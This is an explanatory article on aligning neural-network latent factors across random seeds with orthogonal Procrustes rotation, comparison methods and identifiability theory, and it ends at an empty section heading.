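# Comparing learned latent factors across random seeds with orthogonal Procrustes rotation and stability scores

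## Why the factors of two training runs cannot be compared directly

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers before it gives an answer. Each position in the list is a latent factor, and the network learns what it represents from data rather than having it set in advance. Training starts from random values, which are determined by a number called the seed. A second network trained the same way with a different seed is often about as accurate and has a list of the same length, but no position seems to represent the same thing as it did in the first network.

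Because the factors of two training runs cannot be compared directly, it is hard to tell which factors reflect the data. A factor that appears in only one run may be due to the seed, while one that appears in every run is more likely to reflect the data. To tell these apart, researchers first bring the factors of different runs into one coordinate system, often with an orthogonal Procrustes rotation, which rigidly rotates one run's factors to bring them as close as possible to another's. They then compute a stability score, which is any number that measures the extent to which a factor, or a whole space of factors, reappears when they repeat the training.

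In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from three seeds on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Just before its output layer, each network computes 512 numbers, or factors, for every image. For two of these runs, A and B, A's representation matrix, $Z_A$, contains its factors for all the test images, with one row per image and one column per factor. B's matrix has the same layout. Each row belongs to the same photograph in both matrices, but columns with the same number do not correspond. Li and Ni correlated each column of one run with the same-numbered column of another across images, then averaged the results over all columns and pairs of seeds. The average was 0.003, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

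The distances between pairs of images correlated at 0.823 across the two runs, so two photographs that are far apart in network A tend to be far apart in network B too. The arrangement of the images is therefore rather similar in the two runs, even though the columns hardly match. This can happen if one table is roughly a rotated copy of the other.

### What a rotation leaves alone

A square matrix $Q$ is orthogonal if $Q^\top Q = I$. Here $Q^\top$ is the transpose, which swaps rows and columns, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Lengths survive multiplication by $Q$ because the two matrices cancel:

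$$\|Qv\|^2 = v^\top Q^\top Q\, v = v^\top v = \|v\|^2.$$

The same cancellation preserves the angle between any two vectors. In the plane, the orthogonal matrices are the rotations about the origin and the reflections, but people in this field call both "rotations".

Comparing whole tables takes a measure of size for a matrix, and the usual one is the Frobenius norm: square every entry, add up the squares and take the root,

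$$\|A\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2}.$$

The Frobenius norm of the difference between two representation matrices, $Z_A$ and $Z_B$, combines their disagreement over every input and every factor into one number. Multiplying a matrix on the right by an orthogonal matrix leaves its Frobenius norm unchanged, since each row keeps its length. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that minimizes $\|Z_A Q - Z_B\|_F$.

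*A Generalized Solution of the Orthogonal Procrustes Problem* (Schönemann, 1966) includes an example small enough to check by hand. Four points sit on the horizontal axis at 0.9, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.9, and their targets sit on the diagonal at (0.6, 0.6), (0.4, 0.4), (−0.4, −0.4) and (−0.6, −0.6). The best orthogonal matrix rotates the points 45 degrees counterclockwise, which moves (0.9, 0) to (0.636, 0.636) and reduces the Frobenius norm of the difference from 1.14 to 0.09. The norm cannot reach zero because a rotation preserves each point's distance from the origin, and the outermost points are 0.90 from the origin while their targets are only 0.85 from it.

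### Why training leaves the axes open

Write $h$ for the 512 factors of one image, as a column. The output layer multiplies them by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant $c$, which gives 100 logits, one score per class. Now rotate the factors and undo the rotation in the weights:

$$h' = Qh, \qquad W' = WQ^\top,$$
$$W'h' + c = WQ^\top Q h + c = Wh + c.$$

The logits are the same for every image and every orthogonal $Q$, so the predictions are the same too. The training loss is also unchanged, because it depends on the factors only through the logits. This invariance is called rotational freedom. Li and Ni's training recipe also includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, but the output layer's penalty is the same for both versions because $WQ^\top$ and $W$ have the same Frobenius norm.

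For a real network, the freedom to rotate the factors is only approximate, as Li and Ni point out. The last block of ResNet-18 ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so none of the 512 factors is ever negative. Rotating a list of nonnegative numbers usually makes some of them negative, and this architecture cannot output negative values, so some axes are more natural to the network than others. The factors can still be reordered freely, because reordering is an orthogonal transformation that keeps every number nonnegative. Even if the ReLU ruled out every other rotation, there would be no reason to expect factor 7 in one run to match factor 7 in another.

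The column-by-column correlation of 0.003 could mean that run B merely shuffled A's factors or that it blended them thoroughly. Li and Ni cite a 2016 paper on convergent learning by Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues for the finding that features from different seeds match only partly unit by unit. This suggests that shuffling is not the only difference between runs.

### The same freedom in factor analysis

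Statisticians knew this problem decades before deep learning. Factor analysis explains many observed variables, such as scores on a battery of tests, by a few unobserved ones. In its standard form

$$x = \Lambda f + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ holds one person's test scores, $f$ that person's factor scores, $\Lambda$ the loadings (how strongly each test depends on each factor) and $\varepsilon$ what is left over. Replace $f$ by $Qf$ and $\Lambda$ by $\Lambda Q^\top$ and the product stays as it was. If the factors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the rotated ones are too. The fit to the data is identical.

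Rotating the factors can change how an analyst interprets them. Suppose a vocabulary test loads 0.8 on a verbal factor and 0 on a numerical one, and an arithmetic test does the reverse. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees and one is reflected, both tests load 0.57 on the first new factor, while on the second, vocabulary loads 0.57 and arithmetic loads −0.57. An analyst who sees this version will probably name the factors "general ability" and "words rather than numbers". The two versions sound like different accounts of the mind, but they predict the same correlations, so no amount of test data can distinguish them.

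Tuazon, Abubo and Olea (2024), in *Interpretability Indices and Soft Constraints for Factor Models*, describe how analysts deal with this by rotating the solution until it is easy to read, for instance with the varimax criterion, which favors solutions that tie each variable to one or a few factors. The analysts then judge the result largely by whether it makes sense to them. Sankaran (2021), in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, draws a parallel with deep learning, where the feature in position $l$ of one run need not be related to the feature in position $l$ of the next.

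Suppose someone looks up the photographs with the highest values on factor 7 of run A, finds mostly trees, and names it the "tree factor". The name may describe run A accurately, but it would be a mistake to apply it to column 7 of run B or to claim that the data contain a tree factor. An exactly rotated copy of run A would make the same predictions with the trees spread over hundreds of columns.

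Sorting factors by variance is an unreliable way to match them when the variances change between runs. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in a table, lists them from largest to smallest, and Sankaran contrasts this natural order with deep features, which have none. *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (2025) deals with embeddings (lists of learned factors) from models that engineers retrain daily. A singular value decomposition, the matrix factorization behind principal components, gives each day's model an ordered set of axes, but the variance structure can differ enough between days that the axes still do not align. The paper's method therefore uses one day's embeddings as the reference and rotates every other day's embeddings to match.

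### Same information, same space, same factors

"Do the two runs agree?" is really three questions, and it is easy to answer one of them and believe one has answered another.

One question is whether the two runs hold the same information, so that someone with only B's factors could work out A's, and vice versa. Equal accuracy does not show that they do. Li and Ni cite 2020 work by McCoy and colleagues, which found that one training recipe can yield models that generalize differently. A more direct test is singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Sankaran describes as closely related to his own approach. It reduces each run's table to its main directions of variation, finds the pairs of weighted sums, one from each run, that correlate most strongly, and averages those correlations. It detects only linear relations. It also ignores distances, which is appropriate here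 because multiplying one factor by ten loses no information.

A stricter test is whether the runs share a space. In the ideal case, a rigid rotation maps one table onto the other, and only the direction of the axes differs. *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026), which compares networks that compress their input and then rebuild it, concludes from a close Procrustes fit that the two latent spaces have essentially the same geometry in an arbitrary orientation. Sankaran makes a looser claim, that different runs return different bases for nearly the same subspace. A rotation also aligns the ResNet-18 runs well. Li and Ni fitted it on half of the test images, and on the other half the average column-by-column correlation rose from 0.003 to 0.813 for CIFAR-100 and from 0.005 to 0.902 for CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. They used only three seeds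 for CIFAR-100 and say that they have not tested the size of the effect on networks other than ResNet-18.

It is tempting to read 0.813 as good news about individual factors, and it is not. To share factors, the runs would need to have, for A's factor 7, some one column in B that does the same job. The rotation does not look for such a column. It builds a new one, a weighted sum of all 512 columns of B, with weights chosen to make the rotated table resemble A's. It would have done as well for any other axes. If $R$ is the best rotation of $Z_B$ onto $Z_A$, and someone first turns $Z_A$ by an arbitrary $Q$, then $RQ$ is the best rotation onto the turned table, and

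$$\|Z_B R Q - Z_A Q\|_F = \|Z_B R - Z_A\|_F.$$

The rotated factors give exactly the same error, so a good fit cannot be evidence that A's original axes, which someone may have named, are special.

Training runs that agree more closely on the subspace their factors span can agree less closely on the individual factors. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) reports on sets of directions, called atoms, learned in repeated runs on the representations of seven language models. Between independent runs, the similarity of the subspaces spanned by the atoms ranged from 0.809 to 0.890. When each atom was paired with its counterpart in the other run, the mean cosine (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) ranged from 0.659 to 0.770. Random directions scored only 0.045 to 0.065, so the atoms do recur in part. Gemma had a higher subspace similarity than Mistral (0.878 against 0.845) but a lower mean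 cosine between paired atoms (0.659 against 0.711), so ranking the two models by subspace similarity would give the wrong order for agreement on individual factors.

The share of factors that recur across seeds also depends on how many factors are learned. Sparse autoencoders are networks that express a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found that 93.3% of a sparse autoencoder's features recurred across seeds when its dictionary had only 15, compared with roughly 30% reported for large dictionaries.

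### From factor matching to neural networks

Factor analysis began in the early twentieth century with psychometricians such as Charles Spearman and Karl Pearson, who wanted to measure things like intelligence. Once several groups had extracted factors from several batteries of tests, researchers had to determine which factors were the same. Raymond Cattell published a note on identifying factors in 1949, Ledyard Tucker wrote a US Army report on combining factor studies in 1951, and Barlow published a paper on factors from different experiments in 1954. *Orthogonal Procrustes Rotation for Two or More Matrices* (Ten Berge, 1977) still lists "factor matching" as its first key word.

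Hurley and Cattell introduced the name Procrustes in *The procrustes program*, a 1962 paper about rotating factors towards a structure that the researcher had hypothesized. In the Greek legend, as MacLeod retells it in *Who is Procrustes and What Has He Done With My Data?*, Procrustes was a bandit near Eleusis who offered travellers a bed and then cut or stretched them to fit it. The name suits a method that forces data to fit a theory, but it suits the orthogonal version less well, because an orthogonal matrix doesn't change lengths.

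Bert Green published a solution for the orthogonal case in 1952, but it required tables in which no column is a linear combination of the others. Peter Schönemann removed this condition in his 1964 thesis at the University of Illinois and the 1966 paper based on it. His example of four points on a line needs the more general result because the second column is all zeros. Ten Berge credits the two-table solution to five publications between 1952 and 1966.

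The method was soon extended. According to Crosilla's *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, Schönemann and Carroll (1970) allowed a shift and a change of overall scale along with the rotation. *Generalized procrustes analysis* (Gower, 1975) then fitted any number of tables to their common average instead of to one fixed table. Ten Berge corrected that method's scaling step in 1977. By then the technique was spreading beyond psychology, and it became a standard tool for comparing the shapes of objects such as bones and fossils.

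Neural network researchers have faced the same problem. After the 2016 study of unit-by-unit matching, Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment, a similarity index that rotations do not affect, in 2019, and Alex Williams and colleagues proposed shape metrics in 2021. Also in 2021, Sankaran applied generalized Procrustes analysis to features from repeated training runs of models including variational autoencoders and convolutional networks trained for regression. Li and Ni still used Schönemann's solution for the rotation in 2026.

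## Choosing which transformations to allow

Orthogonal Procrustes allows every rotation and reflection but no other transformation. That suits some models better than others, so an analyst should choose which transformations to allow before fitting anything. The allowed set should contain exactly the transformations that leave the training objective unchanged. Two versions of the factors with the same loss are equally good under the objective, and which one a run reaches may depend on the seed. An alignment that treats versions with different losses as equal hides a real difference between the runs.

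A similarity measure should ignore the differences between equivalent representations and no others. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) takes this rule from identifiability theory, which is about how far the data and the model's assumptions determine the factors. In that theory, two representations are equivalent if they give the data the same likelihood.

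### What each kind of model leaves free

| Model | What the objective leaves free | What narrows the freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis (uncorrelated factors of equal variance) | Any rotation or reflection | A criterion such as varimax, after the fit |
| Principal components | The sign of each component, and rotation among components of equal variance | Unequal variances |
| Independent components | Order, sign and scale | Setting each variance to 1 fixes the scale |
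| ReLU units | Order, and a positive scale for each unit | Weight decay fixes the scale |
| Features read by a linear layer | Any invertible linear map | Weight decay narrows it towards a rotation |
| Embeddings trained only on their distances or dot products | Any rotation or reflection | Nothing in the loss |
| Variational autoencoder | Any rotation, as far as the prior goes | A diagonal posterior breaks most of the symmetry |

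If two principal components have the same variance, every other direction in the plane they span has that variance too, so any two perpendicular axes in the plane describe the data equally well. Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. With variances of 2.01 and 2.00, a slightly different sample can rotate both axes by a large angle.

Independent component analysis (ICA) writes the data as a linear mixture of statistically independent signals. The signals can be reordered, flipped or rescaled without changing the model, as long as the mixing matrix compensates. Rotation mixes the signals together, which generally makes them dependent. However, Gaussian signals with equal variances stay independent under rotation, so ICA can determine the axes only when at most one signal is Gaussian.

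For a ReLU unit, $\mathrm{relu}(ax) = a\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$ whenever $a > 0$, so multiplying the unit's incoming weights by $a$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $a$ leaves the network's output unchanged. Flipping the signs of both sets of weights does not, since $\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ is not $-\mathrm{relu}(x)$. Weight decay adds a penalty of $a^2\|w_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|w_{\text{out}}\|^2/a^2$, which is smallest at a single value of $a$, so at the optimum only the order of the units remains free.

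Weight decay has a similar effect on features that a linear layer reads. Suppose that a linear layer with weights $V$ also produces the features. For any invertible $A$, replacing $V$ by $AV$ and the output weights $W$ by $WA^{-1}$ leaves the logits unchanged. The penalty becomes $\|AV\|_F^2 + \|WA^{-1}\|_F^2$. In a network that already has the smallest possible penalty, $VV^\top = W^\top W$. If $P$ stands for this matrix and $M$ for $A^\top A$, then

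$$\|AV\|_F^2 + \|WA^{-1}\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(MP) + \mathrm{tr}(M^{-1}P) \ge 2\,\mathrm{tr}(P).$$

When $P$ is invertible, equality holds only for $M = I$, which means that $A$ is orthogonal. The argument holds only with a penalty on both layers, because with a penalty on $W$ alone, training could keep lowering the penalty by making the features larger and the output weights smaller. Real training also stops short of the exact minimum, so the penalties only partly narrow the set of possible transformations.

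A variational autoencoder encodes each input as a narrow Gaussian distribution and decodes points drawn from it. Together, these distributions should resemble the prior, a standard normal distribution, which rotation leaves unchanged. *From Core to Detail* (Galperin and Köthe, 2026) uses this symmetry as a simple example of why such models need not find stable factors. However, the encoder usually gives each distribution a diagonal covariance matrix, $D$. A rotation $Q$ turns $D$ into $QDQ^\top$, which is generally not diagonal, so the encoder cannot produce the rotated distribution. Rotation remains possible only among coordinates with equal variance, including any that the model leaves unused.

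Changing the training objective can leave fewer transformations to allow. Galperin and Köthe trained normalizing flows, invertible networks that turn a standard normal distribution into data. They added a penalty that is zero only if varying each factor alone moves the output at right angles to the effects of all the others. Rotating the latent space generally breaks this property. In theory, sorting the factors by importance then leaves only their signs undetermined. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, up to 150 features recurred across seeds, compared with at most 16 for tuned variational autoencoders and none for ordinary flows. They used a penalty rather than a strict constraint because they suspect that strictly orthogonal maps cannot fit every distribution.

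### Why data alone do not fix the factors

A disentangled representation has a separate learned factor for each independent factor that generated the data, such as an object's position or color. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabeled data without further assumptions. They showed that if $z$ consists of two or more independent generating factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$.

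The proof builds $f$ in steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard normal variable.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. This mixes all the coordinates but leaves the standard normal distribution as it was.
4. Undo the second step and then the first.

Suppose we convert two uniform factors to the normal scale, rotate them by 45 degrees, and convert them back. The point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is. The point (0.84, 0.5) becomes (1, 0) on the normal scale, (0.71, 0.71) after the rotation, and (0.76, 0.76) back on the uniform scale, so changing only the first original factor changes both new factors.

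A decoder that first undoes $f$ produces the same data from $f(z)$ as the original decoder does from $z$. The data alone therefore cannot determine which set of factors generated them, and a representation that is disentangled for one set is entangled for the other. The map in the example is also nonlinear, so no Procrustes rotation would undo it. The theorem does not apply to ICA, because ICA assumes that the mixing is linear, which rules out such maps.

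The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that favors one solution, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out. To see what happens in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets, using 50 seeds for each setting. The seed and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick good models without labels.

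Recovering the true factors is a different goal from getting the same factors twice. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call a model statistically identifiable if repeated training gives the same representation up to a stated class of transformations, and structurally identifiable if the representation also matches the factors that generated the data. An architecture that always favored the tangled version $f(z)$ would be perfectly stable without ever recovering the true factors.

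### When the outputs fix the features

Labels help because they tie the features to known outputs. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that give the answer $y$ to the input $x$ with probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\!\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ holds the $M$ features just before the output layer, and $g(y)$ is the vector of output weights for $y$. Image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 have this form; in language models, $y$ is the next token.

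Suppose that two runs, one marked with a prime, give equal probabilities for every input. Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

$$\big(g'(y_1) - g'(y_2)\big)^\top f'(x) = \big(g(y_1) - g(y_2)\big)^\top f(x).$$

Now collect $M$ such pairs of answers and put the difference vectors into the columns of two square matrices, $L'$ and $L$. Then $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$. If both matrices are invertible,

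$$f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top f(x),$$

so one fixed linear map relates the features of the two runs for every input.

Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that the matrices be invertible the diversity condition. A classifier with $M$ features needs at least $M + 1$ classes to meet it. The smallest GPT-2 easily meets it, with 768 features and about 50,000 tokens as classes. Li and Ni's ResNet-18 networks have 512 features but at most 100 classes, so they don't meet it. Their outputs depend on at most 99 independent combinations of the features, so the theorem doesn't explain why a rotation aligns the remaining dimensions of the feature space.

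The theorem also requires the two runs to agree exactly, which would take unlimited data and perfect training. To see how close real models come, Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of image models on CIFAR-10. The features became more linearly similar with more data and wider hidden layers. They also compared four GPT-2 models of different sizes on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers, which the theorem covers, correlated much more strongly between models than three earlier layers.

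Nearly equal outputs do not guarantee nearly equivalent features. Nielsen and colleagues prove this with a classifier that has one cluster of features per class, each lined up with its class's output vector. A second classifier has the same clusters and output vectors, but with the classes reshuffled among them. As the output vectors of both classifiers grow longer, both give the correct class a probability closer to 1, and the difference between their output distributions shrinks towards zero. The clusters stay where they are, and for a suitable reshuffling no linear map takes one classifier's arrangement to the other's. They also found that some CIFAR-10 models with similarly good performance had quite different features. However, they prove that features must be similar if the outputs are close under a stricter distance based on the variation in log-probabilities.

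Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to layers deep inside a network. They assume that the network's final outputs are the same in every run and that the layers above the chosen one stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$. The features then agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most a constant times $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$. The bound loosens quickly as $L$ grows, with the square root rising from 0.14 when $L$ is 0.01 to 0.46 when $L$ is 0.1. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to test on real networks.

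They also show how to remove most of the remaining freedom without comparing runs. Whitening each run's features makes them uncorrelated with equal variance, which reduces an unknown linear map to a rotation. ICA then fixes the axes up to order and sign if the features are suitably non-Gaussian. A fitted rotation reduced error relative to plain reordering, and ICA achieved 40% of that reduction for two ResNet-18 classifiers and 25% for two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model.

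### Four ways to align two runs

Permutation matching pairs each column of one run with a column of the other. In the matrix $C = Z_A^\top Z_B$, the entry $c_{ij}$ is large when column $i$ of run A and column $j$ of run B rise and fall together. Minimizing the squared error then means choosing one entry from each row and each column of $C$ to maximize their sum. This is the linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. Picking the best remaining pair at each step can miss the largest sum. Suppose A's first column scores 0.9 and 0.8 with B's two columns, and A's second scores 0.8 and 0.1. Taking the 0.9 first leaves only the 0.1, for a total of 1.0, whereas the best assignment takes both 0.8s, for a total of 1.6. If signs are also arbitrary, as in ICA, the analyst uses the absolute values of the entries.

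Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is SVCCA without its first step, which reduces each table to its main directions. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) shows that CCA amounts to whitening both tables and then rotating one onto the other. Unrestricted linear regression predicts one run's columns from the other's, and its score is the share of variance it explains.

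A small example shows how much the choice of transformations matters. Let $u$ and $v$ be uncorrelated signals with mean 0 and variance 1. For permutation matching and Procrustes, the score below is the cosine between the two tables after the best alignment. For CCA, it is the average correlation over the columns of the narrower run.

| Run A | Run B | Permutation | Procrustes | CCA | Regression, B from A | Regression, A from B |
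|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u,\ v$ | $v,\ u$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $u,\ v$ | $(u+v)/\sqrt2,\ (u-v)/\sqrt2$ | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $10u,\ v$ | $u,\ 10v$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $u,\ v$ | $u$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Permutation matching keeps each column intact and removes only differences in column order. Procrustes preserves lengths and angles but can mix columns, so, as in the second pair of runs, a close fit doesn't show whether the individual columns recur. It has to allow reflections as well as proper rotations because reordering columns can require a reflection, as *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) notes.

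CCA preserves what a linear readout could recover but hides the relative size of the signals. In the third pair, $u$ dominates run A and $v$ dominates run B, so inputs that are neighbors in one run may be far apart in the other, yet CCA gives a perfect score. Regression hides this difference too, and it can also hide lost information if the analyst predicts in only one direction. In the last pair, run A predicts run B perfectly although B has lost $v$.

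### Allowing too little and too much

A stable model looks unstable when the comparison allows too few transformations. Li and Ni's column-by-column correlation of 0.003 is an extreme case, since it doesn't even allow reordering. Allowing too many transformations makes different runs look alike, and this mistake is harder to notice because a larger class never fits worse on the data used for fitting. Every permutation matrix is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so the fitting error can't increase when moving from permutations to orthogonal matrices, or from those to all invertible matrices.

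Nelson and colleagues report all three fits for the same pairs of models. The errors below are average distances relative to the width of the feature cloud. The rotation fit also includes a change of overall scale.

| Pair of runs | Permutation | Rotation | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

For ResNet-18, the rotation reduces the error by 46%, and an unrestricted linear map reduces the remaining error by 15%. A rotation therefore achieves most of the error reduction that a linear map can. The further reduction is weak evidence that the runs differ by more than a rotation, because a linear map between two sets of 512 factors has 262,144 adjustable parameters, about twice as many as a rotation.

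Researchers disagree about whether to ignore all invertible maps or only rotations. Roeder and colleagues' theorem supports ignoring the wider class, since a linear output layer can undo any invertible map. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues argue that the course of training matters too. If the initial weights have no preferred direction, rotating the activations doesn't change the distribution of possible training paths, but an arbitrary linear map would. They add that networks from different seeds have similar large principal components, and CCA ignores this agreement because it gives every direction equal weight. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also questions ignoring all invertible maps, because batch normalization, a common rescaling step, is an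 invertible linear map that changes how a network behaves.

Kornblith and colleagues' argument is stronger when distances between inputs matter, as in a search for similar items. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, tested this on models that learn film embeddings from users' ratings. They retrained the model on successive months of data and aligned each new version with the first. A Procrustes rotation worked better than an unrestricted linear map, both for finding similar films across versions and for predicting genres with classifiers trained on the first version. The linear map fits the old embeddings more closely but distorts the distances between the new ones.

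Maystre and colleagues also prove that a good rotation exists if the two runs have similar dot products. If the average squared difference in dot products over all pairs of inputs is at most $\delta^2$, the best rotation leaves an average squared distance of at most $\sqrt{2D}\,\delta$ between matching vectors, where $D$ is the number of factors. With 512 factors, $\sqrt{2D}$ is 32, so for vectors of length 1 and $\delta = 0.01$, the average squared distance is at most 0.32 and the average cosine is at least 0.84.

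CCA is a reasonable choice when the objective determines the features only up to an invertible map and only a linear readout will use them. Williams and colleagues offer partial whitening as a compromise, with a parameter that moves gradually from CCA to Procrustes. For models whose axes have meaning, such as those with ReLU units or sparse autoencoder features, permutation matching should come first, because a rotation would remove the meaning of those axes.

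### Runs of unequal width

An orthogonal matrix is square, so Procrustes requires both tables to have the same number of columns. Williams and colleagues suggest either adding columns of zeros to the narrower table or using principal components to reduce both tables to a common width. Adding zeros preserves every distance, and any extra variation in the wider run counts as disagreement. Using principal components discards the directions of least variance, so the score does not measure differences in those directions. An analyst who reduces the tables should report how much variance the retained components explain. Wider layers may also have larger total activations, and dividing each centered table by its Frobenius norm corrects for this.

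Permutation matching can leave some columns of the wider run without a partner. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) generalizes permutation matching to unequal widths, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). CCA and regression already work with unequal widths, but they need many more inputs than columns. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by all invertible maps becomes useless once the width reaches the number of inputs. For example, two tables of noise with 512 columns and 500 rows would get a perfect CCA score. Even with enough inputs, low-variance directions that are mostly noise can produce high correlations by chance, so Roeder and colleagues compared the GPT-2 models with SVCCA, which removes those directions first.

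## Computing the rotation between two runs

Let $A$ be the representation matrix of the reference run and $B$ the matrix of the other run. Both have $n$ rows, one per input, and $d$ columns, one per factor. If only rotations and reflections are allowed, aligning $B$ with $A$ means finding the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimizes $\|BR - A\|_F$. A single singular value decomposition gives $R$ exactly.

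### Deriving the solution

Squaring the norm and multiplying out gives

$$\|BR - A\|_F^2 = \|B\|_F^2 + \|A\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top B^\top A),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a square matrix's diagonal entries. The first term does not contain $R$ because a rotation leaves the norm of $B$ unchanged. Minimizing the error therefore means maximizing $\mathrm{tr}(R^\top M)$, where $M = B^\top A$ is the transpose of the matrix $C$ that permutation matching uses.

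The singular value decomposition writes $M$ as $USV^\top$. Here $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_d \ge 0$. Moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other does not change the trace, so

$$\mathrm{tr}(R^\top U S V^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(S\,V^\top R^\top U) = \sum_i s_i w_{ii}, \qquad W = V^\top R^\top U.$$

$W$ is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too. Its columns have length 1, and no entry can exceed 1. The sum is therefore at most $s_1 + \dots + s_d$, and it reaches this value when $W = I$. Solving $V^\top R^\top U = I$ for $R$ gives

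$$R = UV^\top, \qquad \min_R \|BR - A\|_F^2 = \|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2 - 2\sum_i s_i.$$

The decomposition pairs directions in the two spaces by how strongly they covary, and $R$ rotates each direction $u_i$ of run B onto its partner $v_i$ in run A. $R$ does not include the singular values, so it aligns a weakly related pair as fully as a strongly related one.

*Approximating the Little Grothendieck Problem over the Orthogonal and Unitary Groups* (Bandeira, Kennedy and Singer, 2013) describes $UV^\top$ as the polar component of $M$. This is the orthogonal matrix closest to $M$ in the Frobenius norm, and it equals $M(M^\top M)^{-1/2}$ when $M$ is invertible.

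### A worked example

Take two runs with two factors and four inputs.

| Input | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | (−1.6, −1.2) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0.6, −0.8) |

Multiplying $B^\top$ by $A$ gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 6.4 & -1.2 \\ 4.8 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $M$ are perpendicular and have lengths 8 and 2, so these are the singular values. $V$ is the identity, and $U$ holds the columns of $M$ divided by their lengths:

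$$R = UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix rotates the points of run B clockwise by about 37 degrees. The first row becomes $(1.6 \cdot 0.8 + 1.2 \cdot 0.6,\ -1.6 \cdot 0.6 + 1.2 \cdot 0.8) = (2, 0)$, which matches run A, and the other rows match too. Both tables have a squared norm of 10, so the formula for the minimum gives $10 + 10 - 2(8 + 2) = 0$, consistent with an exact match.

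Before the rotation, the two first columns correlate at about 0.94 and the two second columns at about 0.55. Afterwards, both correlations are 1. The 37-degree difference between the runs lowers the second correlation much more because run A's first factor has four times the variance of its second, so mixing some of the first factor into the second changes it more than the reverse. Someone looking only at the raw correlations might conclude that the first factor was stable and the second was not, even though the two runs contain exactly the same points.

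### The same formula in other notations

The formula for the solution varies between papers. Li and Ni put inputs in rows, as here. Maystre and colleagues put them in columns and multiply by the rotation on the left. Jasa, Bergmann and colleagues (2025), in *Procrustes Problems on Random Matrices*, also put inputs in columns but decompose the transposed product, which swaps $U$ and $V$ in the formula.

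| Source | Quantity to minimize | Matrix to decompose as $USV^\top$ | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The derivation above | $\lVert BR - A\rVert_F$ | $B^\top A$ | $UV^\top$ |
| Li and Ni | $\lVert Z_aR - Z_b\rVert_F$ | $Z_a^\top Z_b$ | $UV^\top$ |
| Maystre and colleagues | $\lVert QX - Y\rVert_F$ | $YX^\top$ | $UV^\top$ |
| Jasa and colleagues | $\lVert A - WB\rVert_F$ | $BA^\top$ | $VU^\top$ |

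Copying the product from one row and the rotation from another gives the transpose of the right matrix. The transpose is still orthogonal, so checking that $R^\top R = I$ will not catch the mistake. In the example, it rotates run B the wrong way and raises the squared error from 4 to 14.4. Confusingly, many numerical libraries also return $V^\top$ where the user expects $V$. A safe test is to compare $\mathrm{tr}(R^\top M)$ with the sum of the singular values, since only a best rotation makes them equal.

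### Centering and scaling the columns

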